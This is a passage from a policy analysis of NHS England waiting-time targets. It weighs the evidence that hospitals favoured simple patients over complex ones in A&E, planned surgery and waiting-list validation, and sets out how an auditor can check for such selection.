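Hospital 4's very short stays show that such a practice can be hard to judge. Tenbensel and colleagues accepted that sending a patient straight to a suitable unit is often good care, but they objected to counting these patients as emergency visits, since the emergency staff had not looked after them. Removing them would lower the hospital's figure only from 97.8% to about 97.1%, because so few of the other patients were late. The same practice would raise a struggling hospital's figure much more. If 24% of its counted visits were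 of this kind and it reported 80%, the figure for everyone else would be about 74%.

None of this shows that complex patients got worse care. The patients staff move to a short-stay unit just before the limit are probably more complex than average, and moving them is the opposite of refusing them. The auditor has to find out how quickly a senior doctor saw them after the move, whether they got the tests they needed, and how many soon came back to the emergency department.

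Patients in England who go directly to a same-day emergency care unit drop out of the A&E figures. Many of them need enough tests that they would have been at risk of breaching the waiting-time target. The headline percentage can therefore rise when such a unit opens, even if waits in the emergency department stay the same. NHS England requires every type 1 department to offer this care 12 hours a day, seven days a week, according to the National Audit Office, so most hospitals now have this route. An auditor comparing years should count these patients alongside those in A&E.

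### The push of March 2024

NHS England's first interim target was for 76% of patients to leave within four hours in March 2024. The trade journal HSJ reported that, when the target was new, Adrian Boyle, then president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), told MPs it could create "perverse incentives" for some managers.

NHS England's *Urgent and emergency care winter incentive* set out a £150 million fund for capital spending, such as buildings and equipment. To qualify, a trust (an organisation that runs one or more NHS hospitals) had to meet the four-hour target for an average of 80% of patients from January to March 2024 and promptly take over the care of most patients arriving by ambulance.

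In *76% four hour standard*, a January 2024 letter to London's health leaders, NHS England told hospitals to redirect suitable patients at the door and make the most of urgent treatment centres, and promised daily monitoring. An appendix listed measures to focus on, including a higher share of patients attending type 3 departments and a lower share attending type 1. The instructions went beyond concentrating on easy cases, since NHS England also asked for prompt assessment of everyone and warned hospitals not to fill same-day units with patients who needed a bed.

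With less than three weeks of March left, a second letter, NHS England's *Urgent and emergency care capital incentive scheme*, added prizes for that month alone. The ten trusts with the highest four-hour percentages would receive £2 million each. So would the ten that had improved most since January, and the next ten would get £1 million each. A trust could win at most £4 million. The letter included nearby type 3 attendances in each trust's result to compare major hospitals on a "like-with-like" basis.

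Doctors' organisations quickly objected. In the Society for Acute Medicine's *Number of 12 hour waits 'staggering and simply unacceptable'* (2024), its past president Tim Cooksley called it "clinically illogical" to improve the data by processing less urgent cases while the sickest waited longer. He predicted that results might dip in April. RCEM's *A&E performance improvements "difficult to celebrate"* repeated the college's concern that hospitals would concentrate on "quick wins". In a statement on 28 March, RCEM (2024) called the prizes "potentially divisive" and said it would prefer rewards based on a whole quarter.

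NHS England's two letters did not address the risk of selection. The closest it came to a reply was in May, when it changed the next year's scheme to include prizes for keeping down 12-hour waits (ITV News, *Hospitals in England to be offered cash incentives*, 2024). NHS England also pointed to the improvement in four-hour results.

The national figures give the critics little support. *Capital Incentive Schemes*, an RCEM analysis by Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle (2025), reports that between February and March 2024 the share of patients who stayed no more than four hours rose by 3.3 percentage points across all departments and by 4.4 points in major ones. The overall result of 74.3% still missed the target. But the share of patients in major departments who stayed 12 hours or longer fell by one point, when it should have risen if departments were leaving the sickest until last. RCEM noted that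 the 12-hour share fell again in April, although the four-hour figure for major departments slipped from 60.9% to 60.4%.

Pressure on hospitals usually eases as winter ends, so long waits might have fallen further even without the prizes. Boothman and colleagues thought the changes might be no larger than normal variation. They saw a rise of 1.9 points between December 2024 and January 2025 that had no apparent link to an incentive.

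Results for individual trusts are more suspicious. When NHS England ran a similar competition in March 2025, one trust rose 21 points in a month, from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March. It then had the steepest fall of the trusts that had surged into the top ten. This pattern is a good reason for an audit.

It does not prove selection, though. Boothman and colleagues also quote a clinician from a department that had improved markedly that March. Managers there had pressed the wards to get patients home, changed how they used community beds and added a porter to the emergency department. Patients began moving to the adult wards within four hours for the first time in months, and the four-hour figure for admitted patients rose sharply. If the hospital had relied on quick wins, that figure would have stayed flat or fallen while the one for discharged patients rose. Any hospital can quickly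 make this comparison from its own records.

Counting type 3 attendances had a large effect on which trusts won awards. Of the 33 awards for four-hour results in 2024–25, 11 went to trusts whose figures benefited from it. One trust rose from 93rd place to 8th for the full year without treating any patient differently. The counting rule also gave managers a reason to put effort into type 3 departments, where patients are easy to see on time. Boothman and colleagues represent the doctors who run type 1 departments, so they have an interest in the argument, but the change in ranking can be checked by simple arithmetic.

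### Selection or a shortage of beds

The pattern that worried the critics in 2024 now appears in several years of national figures. The National Audit Office reported in September 2026 that four-hour performance had recovered from a low of 70.8% in 2022–23 to 74.9% in 2025–26, and from 56.7% to 60.9% in type 1 departments. Meanwhile, about 10% of patients in type 1 and type 2 departments waited 12 hours or more, compared with around 3% before the pandemic. The report cites an Office for National Statistics analysis in which these patients were twice as likely to die within 30 days as people who waited two hours.

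Some of the improvement against the four-hour target comes from a change in which type of department people attended. Between 2022–23 and 2025–26, type 3 attendances rose by 18% and type 1 attendances by 6%. If each type had kept its earlier share of attendances, the 2025–26 result would have been about 73.9%, based on the figures in the report. So roughly one point of the four-point improvement reflects the mix of departments, and most of the rest reflects better results in type 1 departments.

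A shortage of beds explains the long waits well. Between 2011–12 and 2025–26, the number of patients needing admission from A&E rose from 3.7 million to 4.8 million a year, while the number of general hospital beds fell from about 106,000 to 103,000. Average occupancy rose from 87% to 92%. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave accounted for 14.7% of bed days. NHS England estimates from past patterns that the four-hour figure might return to 95% with 115,000 to 120,000 beds.

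The timing also suggests that a shortage of beds caused the long waits. RCEM (2024) counted more than 1.6 million waits of 12 hours or longer in 2022, equal to about a tenth of type 1 attendances. Long waits had therefore reached roughly their present level before the lower interim targets began in 2023, so those targets cannot have caused the original rise.

Extra staff do not seem to have shortened waits much either. Between March 2021 and March 2025, the number of hospital doctors rose by 34% and nurses by 23%, without a matching improvement. If doctors' time were the main shortage, these increases should have made more difference. Some of the extra capacity may have gone into more complicated care, since NHS England estimates that the average admitted patient became 12% to 13% more complex between 2018–19 and 2023–24.

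When a shortage of beds causes the delays, four-hour results can improve while 12-hour waits stay high, even without selection. A frail patient may see a doctor as promptly as a patient with a swollen wrist, but then wait ten hours for a bed. Treating the patient with the swollen wrist faster has almost no effect on that wait, because that patient needs a clinician for only a few minutes and then goes home.

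The national figures are therefore weak evidence of selection. They don't rule it out, because a hospital short of beds still has to decide who gets the next one. Suppose a bed becomes free when one patient has been in the department for three hours and forty minutes and another, equally urgent, has been there for nine hours. Only the first can still count towards the headline measure. If the hospital regularly gives beds to patients like the first, it is selecting, and it benefits from doing so because beds are short.

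An auditor can distinguish selection from a bed shortage by dividing each stay at the decision to admit. A shortage mainly lengthens the wait after that decision. If complex patients also wait longer than equally urgent patients to see a doctor, the shortage is a less convincing explanation, although a crowded department can slow everyone down. For the wait after the decision, the auditor can check whether patients approaching four hours get beds ahead of those who have already passed four hours and need the same kind of ward.

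The national data are too limited to check for selection. The National Audit Office found that NHS England does not routinely measure how well patients progress through hospital, and that it records the reasons for a delayed discharge only for patients who have stayed at least seven days. For now, each hospital has to check for selection using its own records.

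## Checking for selection in planned surgery

A hospital has more opportunity to select patients for planned surgery than for emergency care, because it usually knows the procedure, the patient's age and many of their other illnesses weeks before it books the operation. It can then reorder its waiting list so that complex patients wait longer. The health service can also send straightforward patients to a separate site that refuses complex ones, who then stay on the general hospital's list.

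An auditor can look for reordering in one hospital's booking records, but must compare patients across several hospitals to find selection between hospitals. Most studies of reordering measured only how long patients waited, so they can show that a target changed the order of treatment, but not that complex patients were worse off.

### Admissions just before the limit

Before the 18-week standard, English hospitals had to perform every planned operation within a set time of the patient joining the surgical list. The government cut this limit in steps from 18 months in 2000–01 to six months by 2005–06.

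*The impact of government targets on waiting times for elective surgery* (Dimakou, Parkin and colleagues, 2006) examined admissions for general surgery, orthopaedics and ophthalmology in 2001–02 and 2002–03. For each length of wait, it estimated the chance that a patient still on the list would be admitted at that point. The chance rose sharply as waits approached the limit, which was 15 months in the first year, and fell for patients who had passed it. When the limit dropped to 12 months, the peaks moved earlier.

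As with the departures from emergency departments, medical need can't explain these peaks. In a 2001 National Audit Office survey that Dimakou and colleagues cite, 20% of consultants in three specialties said they had changed the order of their patients to meet the target. But reordering was partly the purpose of the policy, which implied that surgeons had given too little weight to the time people had already waited. The NHS also had no widely used scoring system for urgency, so the researchers had no correct order to compare with the real one.

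An earlier study of orthopaedics by Appleby and colleagues (2005) suggested that the patients who lost their places were mostly "filler cases", short operations that surgeons used to fill spare theatre time. Dimakou and colleagues thought this interpretation somewhat speculative because it relied on a crude before-and-after comparison, but some of their own results fit it. Between the two years, the peak for hip and knee replacements moved earlier, from 15 months to between 12 and 15. The peak for a much smaller operation to free a trapped nerve at the wrist moved later, from between 6 and 12 months to 12 months.

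This is the reverse of cream-skimming. The limit applied to everyone, so hospitals had to fit in the long operations too, which seem to have displaced some of the quick ones. A percentage target is more likely to harm complex patients, because it lets a hospital leave some people waiting past the limit. But these figures compare types of operation, so they can't show whether someone like Mr K, who needs a hip replacement and has angina, waited longer than a fit patient with the same hip problem.

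### Short waits traded for long ones

In *The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care*, Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso (2015) followed 52 hospitals from 1997–98 to 2005–06 in the same three specialties. For each hospital, they plotted the share of patients still waiting after each number of days and compared the 1997 and 2005 curves. If a hospital had treated everyone faster, the whole curve would be lower in 2005. If it had made room for long waiters by delaying other patients, the curve would be lower for long waits but higher for short ones.

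A third of the hospitals had sped up treatment for everyone. At another 58%, long waits had fallen but fewer patients were getting treatment quickly. At three hospitals, everyone waited longer.

Hammersmith Hospital in London changed from the first pattern to the second. In 1997 and 1998, 20% of its patients waited more than a year, and from 2003 nobody did. At first the hospital managed this by treating everyone faster. But as the limit tightened towards six months, it seems to have run out of ways to do more. In 2005 it treated a smaller share of patients within four months than it had before the targets existed.

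Admissions bunched before the waiting-time limit at almost every hospital, including those that had sped up treatment for everyone. So an auditor who finds bunching still has to check whether short waits got longer and which patients were affected, because delaying an urgent patient matters much more than delaying one brought in to fill a gap in the schedule.

To see whether the trade did any harm, the researchers compared patients treated in 2005 at hospitals that had traded short waits for long ones with patients at hospitals that had sped up everyone's treatment. In the first group, the odds of dying in hospital or moving to another ward or hospital were about 1.5 times as high, and the odds of a longer than average stay were about 1.25 times as high. Deaths alone did not differ significantly, but only about 0.12% of patients died, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The researchers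 adjusted for age, sex, deprivation, specialty, recorded complications or other illnesses, and the hospital's size and type.

However, these results cover a single year, so the hospitals that made the trade may have had worse outcomes before the targets. The researchers also put the three hospitals where everyone waited longer in the same group. A move to another ward might reflect local recovery arrangements more than poor care.

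Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) found no systematic effect on patients' outcomes. According to Dimakou and colleagues (2015), that study followed hospitals from 2000–01 to 2004–05 and measured the pressure on each by the share of patients who would breach the target in the next quarter if nobody treated them. They object that this measures only bunching, which nearly all hospitals did, and not what was different about the hospitals that delayed other patients. The objection is reasonable, but following the same hospitals over time is still a better way to detect harm than comparing different hospitals in one year. The evidence that delaying other patients to meet the target did harm is therefore weak.

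The 2015 study measured timing and used patients' other illnesses only to adjust the results. Its one hint about complexity is a footnote reporting that patients with recorded complications were more common at the hospitals that had sped up everyone's treatment. This could mean that the other hospitals avoided complex patients. But there is no earlier figure for comparison, and the codes combine illnesses that patients already had with problems that arose during their care.

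### Long waiters left on the list

Findlay's 27-patient list showed how the best booking order changes with the target. Findlay also counted how often hospitals responded to the pre-2015 penalty for treating too many patients who had waited a long time.

Findlay (2014), in *18-weeks targets push pressured Trusts into perverse patient scheduling*, examined 794 surgical services, each of them one specialty at one trust. He classed a service as booking perversely in a given month if it met three conditions:

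- It began the month with less than 92% of its list under 18 weeks, so it had plenty of long waiters to treat.
- It met the targets for treated patients that month (90% of admitted patients and 95% of outpatients within 18 weeks), so it could not have treated many of those long waiters.
- It ended the month still below 92%, so it had not dealt with them in another way, such as by paying another provider or validating the list.

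In an average month, 14% of the services that began below 92% met all three conditions. Over the 11 months to March 2014, 33% of them did so at least once, and 58% of trusts had at least one such service.

One service narrowly met the target for admitted patients while people on its list waited more than 30 weeks, some nearly a year. From November 2013 to January 2014 it broke the target to admit long-waiting patients, and waits stopped growing. Then it went back to meeting the target, and waits grew again.

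The monthly figure of 14% is a better guide than 33% or 58% to how common the practice was, because a service could meet the conditions once in 11 months by chance, perhaps when a surgeon who did the longest operations was away. Findlay credits the other 42% of trusts with accepting penalties to treat their longest waiters, but some of them may have had few long waiters to begin with.

The patients left waiting may have included many complex ones, who are harder to book, but he had data only on timing, not on their health or the length of their operations.

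The targets for treated patients have gone, so the count doesn't show how often this happens now, but an auditor can still run the test on the figures that hospitals report. The test may even be more useful today, because the present formula gives a hospital no reason to leave long waiters as a group on the list. If a service does so month after month, there must be another explanation. One possibility to check is that these patients need longer operations.

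### Trusts just above 92%

Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, looked for a threshold effect at the 92% target. They ran a density test, which checks for a sudden jump in the number of results at a chosen point, on monthly figures for England's general hospital trusts from January 2016 to September 2021. They repeated the test for 13 treatment groups, such as cardiology and general surgery.

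| Financial year | Median share under 18 weeks | Threshold effect across all patients? | Treatment groups with a significant effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015–16 (three months) | 92% | Yes | 6 of 13 |
| 2016–17 | 92% | Yes | 9 of 13 |
| 2017–18 | 91% | Yes | 3 of 13 |
| 2018–19 | 89% | Yes | 5 of 13 |
| 2019–20 | 85% | Yes | 5 of 13 |
| 2020–21 | 64% | No | 2 of 12 |
| 2021–22 (six months) | 70% | No | 1 of 10 |

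In each of the first five years, far more results than expected were at 92%, and the number dropped sharply just above it. This clustering disappeared during the pandemic, when hardly any trust could reach the target.

Fines do not seem to have been the main cause. At first, a trust that missed the target could lose up to 2.5% of its healthcare income, but after the government formally abolished the fines in 2017–18, the cluster of results at 92% shrank only slightly. Quinn and colleagues speculate that trusts wanted to avoid looking worse than their peers. Regulators also kept pressing trusts that missed the target.

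The heap of results at 92% may contain fewer trusts than it appears to, because each monthly result counts separately. One trust that stayed at 92% all year would add 12 results.

Quinn and colleagues suggest that hospitals chose patients about to reach 18 weeks over those who had waited less time and those who had already breached. The formula explains only the first preference. Suppose 10 of the 100 pathways on a list are past 18 weeks and one more will pass 18 weeks by the end of the month. If the hospital treats the patient who is about to breach, 89 of the remaining 99 pathways will be under 18 weeks at the month end. The result is the same if it treats one of the 10 who have already breached. A manager who cared only about the percentage would choose whichever patient needed less theatre time.

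That choice could disadvantage complex patients, but the published figures don't show patients' health, the length of their operations or how a trust reached 92%. The trust might have reordered its list, altered its data or removed entries. It might also have paid for extra operating sessions until it met the target and then stopped, which would have helped patients without favouring simple cases.

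### Treatment centres that could refuse complex patients

The evidence about complexity is better for selection between providers. In April 2002 the government announced a programme of Independent Sector Treatment Centres, privately run units that would do routine operations for NHS patients free of charge. It placed them mainly in areas at risk of missing the waiting-time limits. From 2006 they carried out between 5% and 10% of orthopaedic operations nationally.

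The centres' contracts listed the patients they could refuse. The criteria varied but typically covered age, poor health and having no carer at home after the operation. The most important criterion was often a score that anaesthetists use to rate a patient's general health, from 1 for someone healthy apart from the surgical problem to 5 for someone gravely ill. Centres could typically refuse anyone with a score of 3 or more, which means severe illness. Mr K's angina might well put him in that group.

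In 2010, patients with a score of 3 or 4 made up 20% of those having hip replacements at NHS hospitals and 19% of those having knee replacements. At the treatment centres, the figures were 6% and 8%. The centres therefore treated healthier patients, but this doesn't show that they left NHS hospitals with sicker patients than before. They may have attracted people who would otherwise have paid for private surgery or gone without it, which need not have changed the mix at NHS hospitals.

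Cooper, Gibbons and Skellern (2016), in *Does Competition from Private Surgical Centres Improve Public Hospitals’ Performance?*, tested this with a difference-in-differences study. They used records of hip and knee replacements for patients aged 55 and over at 161 NHS hospital sites in 2004–05 and 2008–09. Eleven sites had a treatment centre nearby, less than a kilometre away on average, and 101 had none in the area that nearly all their patients came from. The researchers subtracted the change at the 101 sites from the change at the 11, which removed any national trend.

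The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The government chose locations by waiting times, which had almost no correlation with how long patients stayed in hospital. Earlier trends in length of stay and case mix were also broadly similar in the two groups.

Patients at the 11 sites became sicker relative to patients elsewhere. Their average score on an index of 17 serious conditions worsened by about 12%, and the share scoring three or more rose by 6.6 percentage points. In the simplest comparison, they also stayed about half a day longer after surgery, but this difference was only marginally significant. It disappeared after adjustment for patients' characteristics, as expected if sicker patients were the cause.

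The same hospitals also became more efficient. The time between admission and surgery fell by 16%, and the share of patients who had their operation on the day they arrived rose by 24 percentage points. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to competition from the new centres.

The shift in case mix still appeared in several checks, including one that excluded London hospitals. But it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two years of data from each side of the change instead of one. They think this was because the earlier trend among knee patients was slightly different. This result and the small number of hospitals in the main group, only 11, leave some doubt about how large the shift was.

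The number of operations at the 11 sites did not clearly fall. If it stayed about the same while the share of very ill patients rose, these hospitals must have operated on more very ill patients than they otherwise would have. That could be good for complex patients, because it suggests the hospitals used the time they gained to treat them. But fuller recording of patients' illnesses would produce the same figures. The study compared case mix, caseload and time in hospital, so it can't show whether complex patients waited longer for surgery.

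### When separate sites help complex patients

A treatment centre may be right to refuse Mr K. If his heart fails during the operation, he will need intensive care, which the centre does not have. Separate sites can also protect planned operations from cancellation when emergency patients fill the wards. Every fit patient treated at the centre frees theatre time at the general hospital, so Mr K might have his operation sooner than if everyone had stayed on one list.

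This works only if the general hospital keeps enough money and theatre time for the patients who remain. Suppose it has 100 patients waiting for hip replacements, of whom 70 are fit and need 75 minutes each, and 30 are complex and need 130 minutes each. Together they need 9,150 minutes of theatre time. If a treatment centre takes 50 of the fit patients, the hospital does half as many operations, but the theatre time it needs falls by only 41%, to 5,400 minutes.

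With one flat price per operation, the hospital would lose half its income from these patients. To earn as much per minute as before, it would need a price about 18% higher for each remaining operation. If it kept all its theatre time, it could treat another 28 complex patients in the 3,750 minutes freed, but complex patients would gain nothing if managers closed the empty sessions to save money.

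Payment under the original programme created the opposite incentive. The first treatment centres received on average 11% more per procedure than NHS hospitals, partly to cover the cost of setting up. Their contracts also guaranteed payment for an agreed number of operations, even if they did fewer. Meanwhile, general hospitals were moving to prices fixed in advance, which gave them less reason to take patients whose treatment would cost more than the price.

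Similar selection occurs in the United States, which has no national waiting-time target for planned surgery. Cooper and colleagues cite American studies which found that specialist hospitals took the most profitable patients and left the sickest to nearby general hospitals. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays a fixed price for each type of hospital stay, and England modelled its payment system on this. A payment system can therefore encourage selection even without a waiting-time target, and changing the target alone might not stop it.

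Surgical hubs raise the same question within the NHS. A hub does only planned operations and keeps its theatres and beds separate from emergency care. If one trust runs both the hub and the general hospital, the money can stay in that trust, but managers may still move surgeons and anaesthetists to the hub, leaving fewer for patients who cannot go there.

The headline measure could improve even if waits worsen for patients a hub will not accept. Suppose a trust has 700 pathways for patients its hub will accept and 300 for patients it will not, and 65% of each group are under 18 weeks. If the hub raises the first group's figure to 80% while the second group's falls to 50%, the trust's overall figure rises from 65% to 71%.

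An auditor should get the written exclusion criteria for every hub and private provider that takes patients from the list. The auditor should then sort everyone on the list by whether they meet those criteria, wherever they are waiting, and compare the two groups' waits from the original referral. If complex patients' waits have grown since the separate site opened, the auditor should check how much theatre time they have lost and how many patients the site refused. The auditor should also check whether each refusal had a clinical reason, such as the lack of intensive care, or whether the site preferred shorter operations.

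### Planned care in autumn 2026

According to the Health Foundation, the NHS met the 65% interim goal in March 2026 after performance rose 3.8 percentage points between January and March, compared with less than one point in the same period a year earlier. Hospitals had run "sprints", often extra evening and weekend clinics. Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) puts the additional funding at over £100 million and notes that progress stalled in April, when the list began to grow again.

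In July, 65.4% of the 7.3 million pathways on the waiting list were under 18 weeks (NHS England, *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers*, 2026). By the end of August, the list had reached 7.37 million pathways, belonging to 6.24 million people (Turner, *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million*, 2026).

The pledge to return to 92% by July 2029 (March 2029, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact) looks unrealistic. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, reports a Health Foundation projection that, if recent trends continue, by the end of the parliament it will take 35 weeks, not 18, to treat 92% of patients. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) concludes that the government is unlikely to achieve any of its goals for the NHS. In October, Andy Burnham's government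 had not yet said whether the 18-week target would have the same priority as it had under Keir Starmer.

With the national figure at about 65%, few trusts are close enough to 92% for that threshold to affect how they book patients. But each trust also had its own goal for March 2026: to improve by five percentage points and reach at least 60%. A trust that started at 52% needed to reach 60%, while one that started at 61% needed to reach 66%. More than four in ten acute trusts missed at least one part of the goal. An auditor looking for a threshold effect should therefore measure how far each trust finished from its own goal, because a chart of the raw percentages would spread the effect over many values.

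Extra clinics during the sprint can raise the percentage without helping anyone who is waiting for an operation, because clocks can stop without one. To check for selection, a hospital can compare the patients who left its list between January and March 2026 with those who left in the same months of 2025, by procedure, age and other illnesses. If the share of complex patients fell during the sprint and their waits grew, the hospital may have met its goal partly through selection.

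Very long waits have become less common. In March 2026, 1.3% of pathways had lasted more than 52 weeks, down from 8.8% in March 2021 and the lowest share since June 2020. Hospitals in general can't be leaving large numbers of complex patients on the list for years. But that 1.3% is still more than 90,000 pathways, and an auditor with little time should start with the hospital's share of them. If these patients are much sicker than others who need the same operations, or need much more theatre time, the auditor should ask why each of them is still waiting.

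## Checking who leaves the list without treatment

A hospital can raise its 18-week percentage by taking patients off the list without treating them. Removing a patient who has waited more than 18 weeks raises the percentage by the same amount whether the removal follows a four-hour operation or a quick correction to the record. The hospital therefore gains most by checking the records of patients who have waited longer than 18 weeks, who will include any complex patients it has repeatedly passed over.

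Removing patients from the list without treatment is often right, because some long waiters have recovered, moved abroad, paid for private treatment or died, and booking them wastes appointments. An auditor needs to know how many of the people who left still needed care, and whether complex patients were more likely than others to be among them.

### Ways off the list

Validation is the main reason for checking a list. Watson and Fisher (2025) describe three kinds in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, an analysis for QualityWatch, a joint project of the Nuffield Trust and the Health Foundation. Technical validation checks for duplicates and errors. Administrative validation checks whether the patient still needs treatment, often by sending a message. In clinical validation, staff look for patients whose symptoms have gone or who would do better with a different service.

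Patients also leave the list after missing appointments, moving to another hospital or going back to their GP. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* explains the different ways the national figures show these departures.

| How the patient leaves | What the national figures usually show |
| --- | --- |
| Treatment, recorded on time | Completed pathway |
| Treatment in an earlier month, recorded late | Unreported removal |
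| Decision not to treat, return to the GP, or active monitoring | Completed pathway |
| Missed first appointment | Unreported removal, if the pathway was already on the list |
| Duplicate entry | Unreported removal |
| Transfer to another hospital | Unreported removal at the first hospital, unexplained addition at the second |
| No reply to a message | Depends on whether the hospital then closes the pathway, and how |
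| Referral turned back before the clock starts | Nothing |

A pathway can therefore be completed without treatment. In 2025, half of completed pathways with a reported reason ended because the patient started treatment, and 29% ended with a decision not to treat. In *Hospitals*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Karin Smyth (2026) reported that between 574,449 and 716,524 patients left the list each month for reasons other than treatment from July 2024 to September 2025.

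If Mr K's surgeon decides that his heart is too weak for a hip replacement and sends him back to his GP, the hospital reports a completed pathway, so an auditor who examined only unreported removals would miss him. The surgeon's decision may be sound. But if a cardiologist treats his angina and the GP refers him again, his new clock starts at week zero and excludes the months he has already waited.

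Missed appointments may also affect complex patients more, because someone with several illnesses has more appointments to keep and is more likely to be in hospital on the day. The rules partly allow for this, as a hospital should not discharge a patient for missing an appointment if discharge would be against their clinical interests.

### Calculating unreported removals

NHS England calculates unreported removals as whatever is left over when the other figures do not add up:

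Unreported removals = list at start + clock starts − completed pathways − list at end

Here are two months at an imaginary hospital.

| | Last month | This month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List at start | 9,930 | 10,000 |
| Clock starts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Completed pathways | 1,650 | 1,750 |
| Expected list at end | 10,280 | 10,250 |
| Reported list at end | 10,000 | 9,950 |
| Unreported removals | 280 | 300 |

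This month the hospital started 250 more waiting-time clocks than it reported stopping, but its list shrank by 50 because 300 pathways left it without being reported as completed.

Late paperwork causes many of these gaps. Hospitals must submit their figures by the 13th working day of the following month and may count only pathways that ended in the month they are reporting. If a clerk discovers in June that a patient had an operation in March, the pathway drops off the list but does not appear in June's completed total. It stays an unreported removal unless the hospital revises its March figures. A hospital that stops reporting while it installs a new computer system creates a similar gap.

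The result is a net figure, so additions can hide removals. If the hospital accepts 100 patients whose clocks started at another hospital and removes 100 others through validation, the calculation shows zero unreported removals. An auditor has to count the removals one by one from the hospital's records. This is especially important at hospitals that exchange patients with a surgical hub or private centre run by another organisation.

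In *NHS*, another written answer, Smyth (2026) reported 14,460,885 removals in England between April and November 2025, of which 2,069,189 (14.3%) were unreported. In June, Smyth told Parliament that 3.18 million of the 21.8 million removals in the whole of 2025–26 were unreported. Clock starts have continued to exceed completed pathways. NHS England (2026) counted 1,725,997 clock starts and 1,427,355 completed pathways in May 2026, so without unreported removals the list would have grown by almost 300,000 that month.

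### Paying hospitals to check their lists

In 2025–26 NHS England paid hospitals to validate their waiting lists more. It paid £33 for each clock stop above a baseline agreed with the hospital, according to Smyth (2026) in *Surgery*. The payments totalled £32.535 million, a figure that the Conservative health spokesman Stuart Andrew (2026) included in a dossier of parliamentary questions for the statistics regulator. If all the payments were made at the standard rate, they covered about 986,000 extra clock stops.

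Nobody knows how many of those patients had been treated. The government told MPs that it did not hold a central count of pathways removed through validation. It estimated that a "sprint" from April to June 2025 produced around 250,000 more removals than the same weeks of the previous year, but it did not estimate the return on the money.

The flat fee rewards speed, because closing a duplicate earns the same £33 as properly reviewing someone with three illnesses and two open pathways. A clerk can do the first in moments, while the second may need a phone call and a consultant's opinion. In January 2025, HSJ reported warnings that the scheme could be "wide open to gaming". When an MP asked about safeguards, the government cited clinical oversight and national guidance. Under that guidance, a clinician must agree before the hospital returns a patient to the referrer, and a letter must go to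 both the patient and the GP. The government did not say in its answers how often hospitals comply.

### How much of the fall removals explain

England's waiting list fell by about 330,000 pathways in the 18 months after Labour took office in July 2024. Ministers credited record levels of care. Two analyses differed widely on how much of the fall came from unreported removals instead.

In August 2025, Watson and Fisher found an average of 244,578 unreported removals a month over the two years to March 2025, about 3% of the list. In May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals, yet the list fell by 29,814. They concluded that the care hospitals reported was "not enough to explain the reduction". HSJ wrote that the fall was "mainly due to" removals, which is a stronger claim than theirs.

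Sky News reported in February 2026 that unreported removals accounted for about 17% of the change in the waiting list's direction, and increased clinical activity for 83%. It compared the previous government's last 18 months, when there were 4.3 million unreported removals, with Labour's first 18 months, when there were 4.6 million.

The imaginary hospital shows how both accounts can be true. With reported care alone, its list would have grown by 250 this month, so by QualityWatch's reasoning the removals explain the whole fall. Sky News would instead compare the two months. The list went from growing by 70 to shrinking by 50, a change of 120. Completed pathways rose by 100 and removals by only 20, so removals account for 17% of the change.

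A third calculation gives yet another answer. If removals had stayed at last month's 280, the list would have fallen by 30 instead of 50, so the increase explains 40% of the fall. Sky News did this sum too: with removals at their earlier level, the national list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000. On that basis, extra removals explain two-thirds of the fall. (They would also explain about 30% of the swing from a rise of 400,000 to a fall of 330,000, so the 17% must come from a calculation that the article does not set out.)

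Sky's comparison better shows what changed under the new government because it excludes the removals that happen every month. QualityWatch's is more useful for judging whether reported care had caught up with demand, and it shows that care had not. Neither comparison can distinguish untreated patients from those whose operations the hospital recorded late.

According to Healthcare Management's *Think tank*, the Health Foundation came to a similar conclusion about Further Faster 20, a scheme that sent teams of specialists to 20 trusts to cut their lists. For every 100 pathways on their lists, trusts outside the scheme added 276.6, completed 236.2 and removed 41.7 for other reasons (unreported removals), so their lists shrank by 1.3%. Trusts in the scheme cut their lists further, mainly because they received fewer referrals. Without unreported removals, lists would have grown in both groups.

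The effect also varies from month to month. Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* found no clear sign that validation caused a drop of 87,000 pathways in November 2025, since unreported removals were not especially high that month. Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* reported that these removals rose again in January. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* reported that experts attributed most of the improvement in March 2026, when England reached its 65% goal, to a record spike in unreported removals. An auditor comparing patients who left during the push to reach that goal with those who left a year earlier should therefore analyse treated and untreated patients separately.

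### NHS England's reply

NHS England disputes that removals are driving the fall. In 2025 it told HSJ that hospitals were treating 2,300 more patients a day than a year before and that validation had only a small effect. The BBC's *Hospital treatments failing to meet demand, say experts* describes internal documents that are hard to reconcile with this claim. According to these documents, validation took 100,000 off the list in April and May 2025, when the list would otherwise have grown.

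Chris Roebuck, its head of statistics, told Sky News that unreported removals had been around 15% of the total "for decades" and were now lower than before the pandemic. He described validation as a routine clinical process that stops people who need specialist care from waiting behind entries left on the list by mistake.

The data support the comparison with the years before the pandemic. Unreported removals averaged 281,000 a month, or 17% of all removals, from October 2015 until the pandemic, and have averaged 14% since 2021. The data don't go back far enough to support "for decades", because hospitals only began reporting clock starts in October 2015 and unreported removals can't be calculated without them.

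NHS England also linked the removals to records of hospital visits. In 2025, at least 73% of unreported removals involved outpatient or inpatient activity, compared with at least 87% of completed pathways. Both figures are minimums because the method leaves out scans and cannot match every visit to a pathway. About a third of patients in each group had further hospital activity after the clock stopped, which often means treatment had begun.

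Hospitals had recorded a valid reason for 113,000 unreported removals in 2025. In 49% of these, the patient had started treatment, almost the same share as among completed pathways. Another 23% followed a decision not to treat. The clearest difference was in missed first appointments, which accounted for 11% of these removals and 1% of completed pathways.

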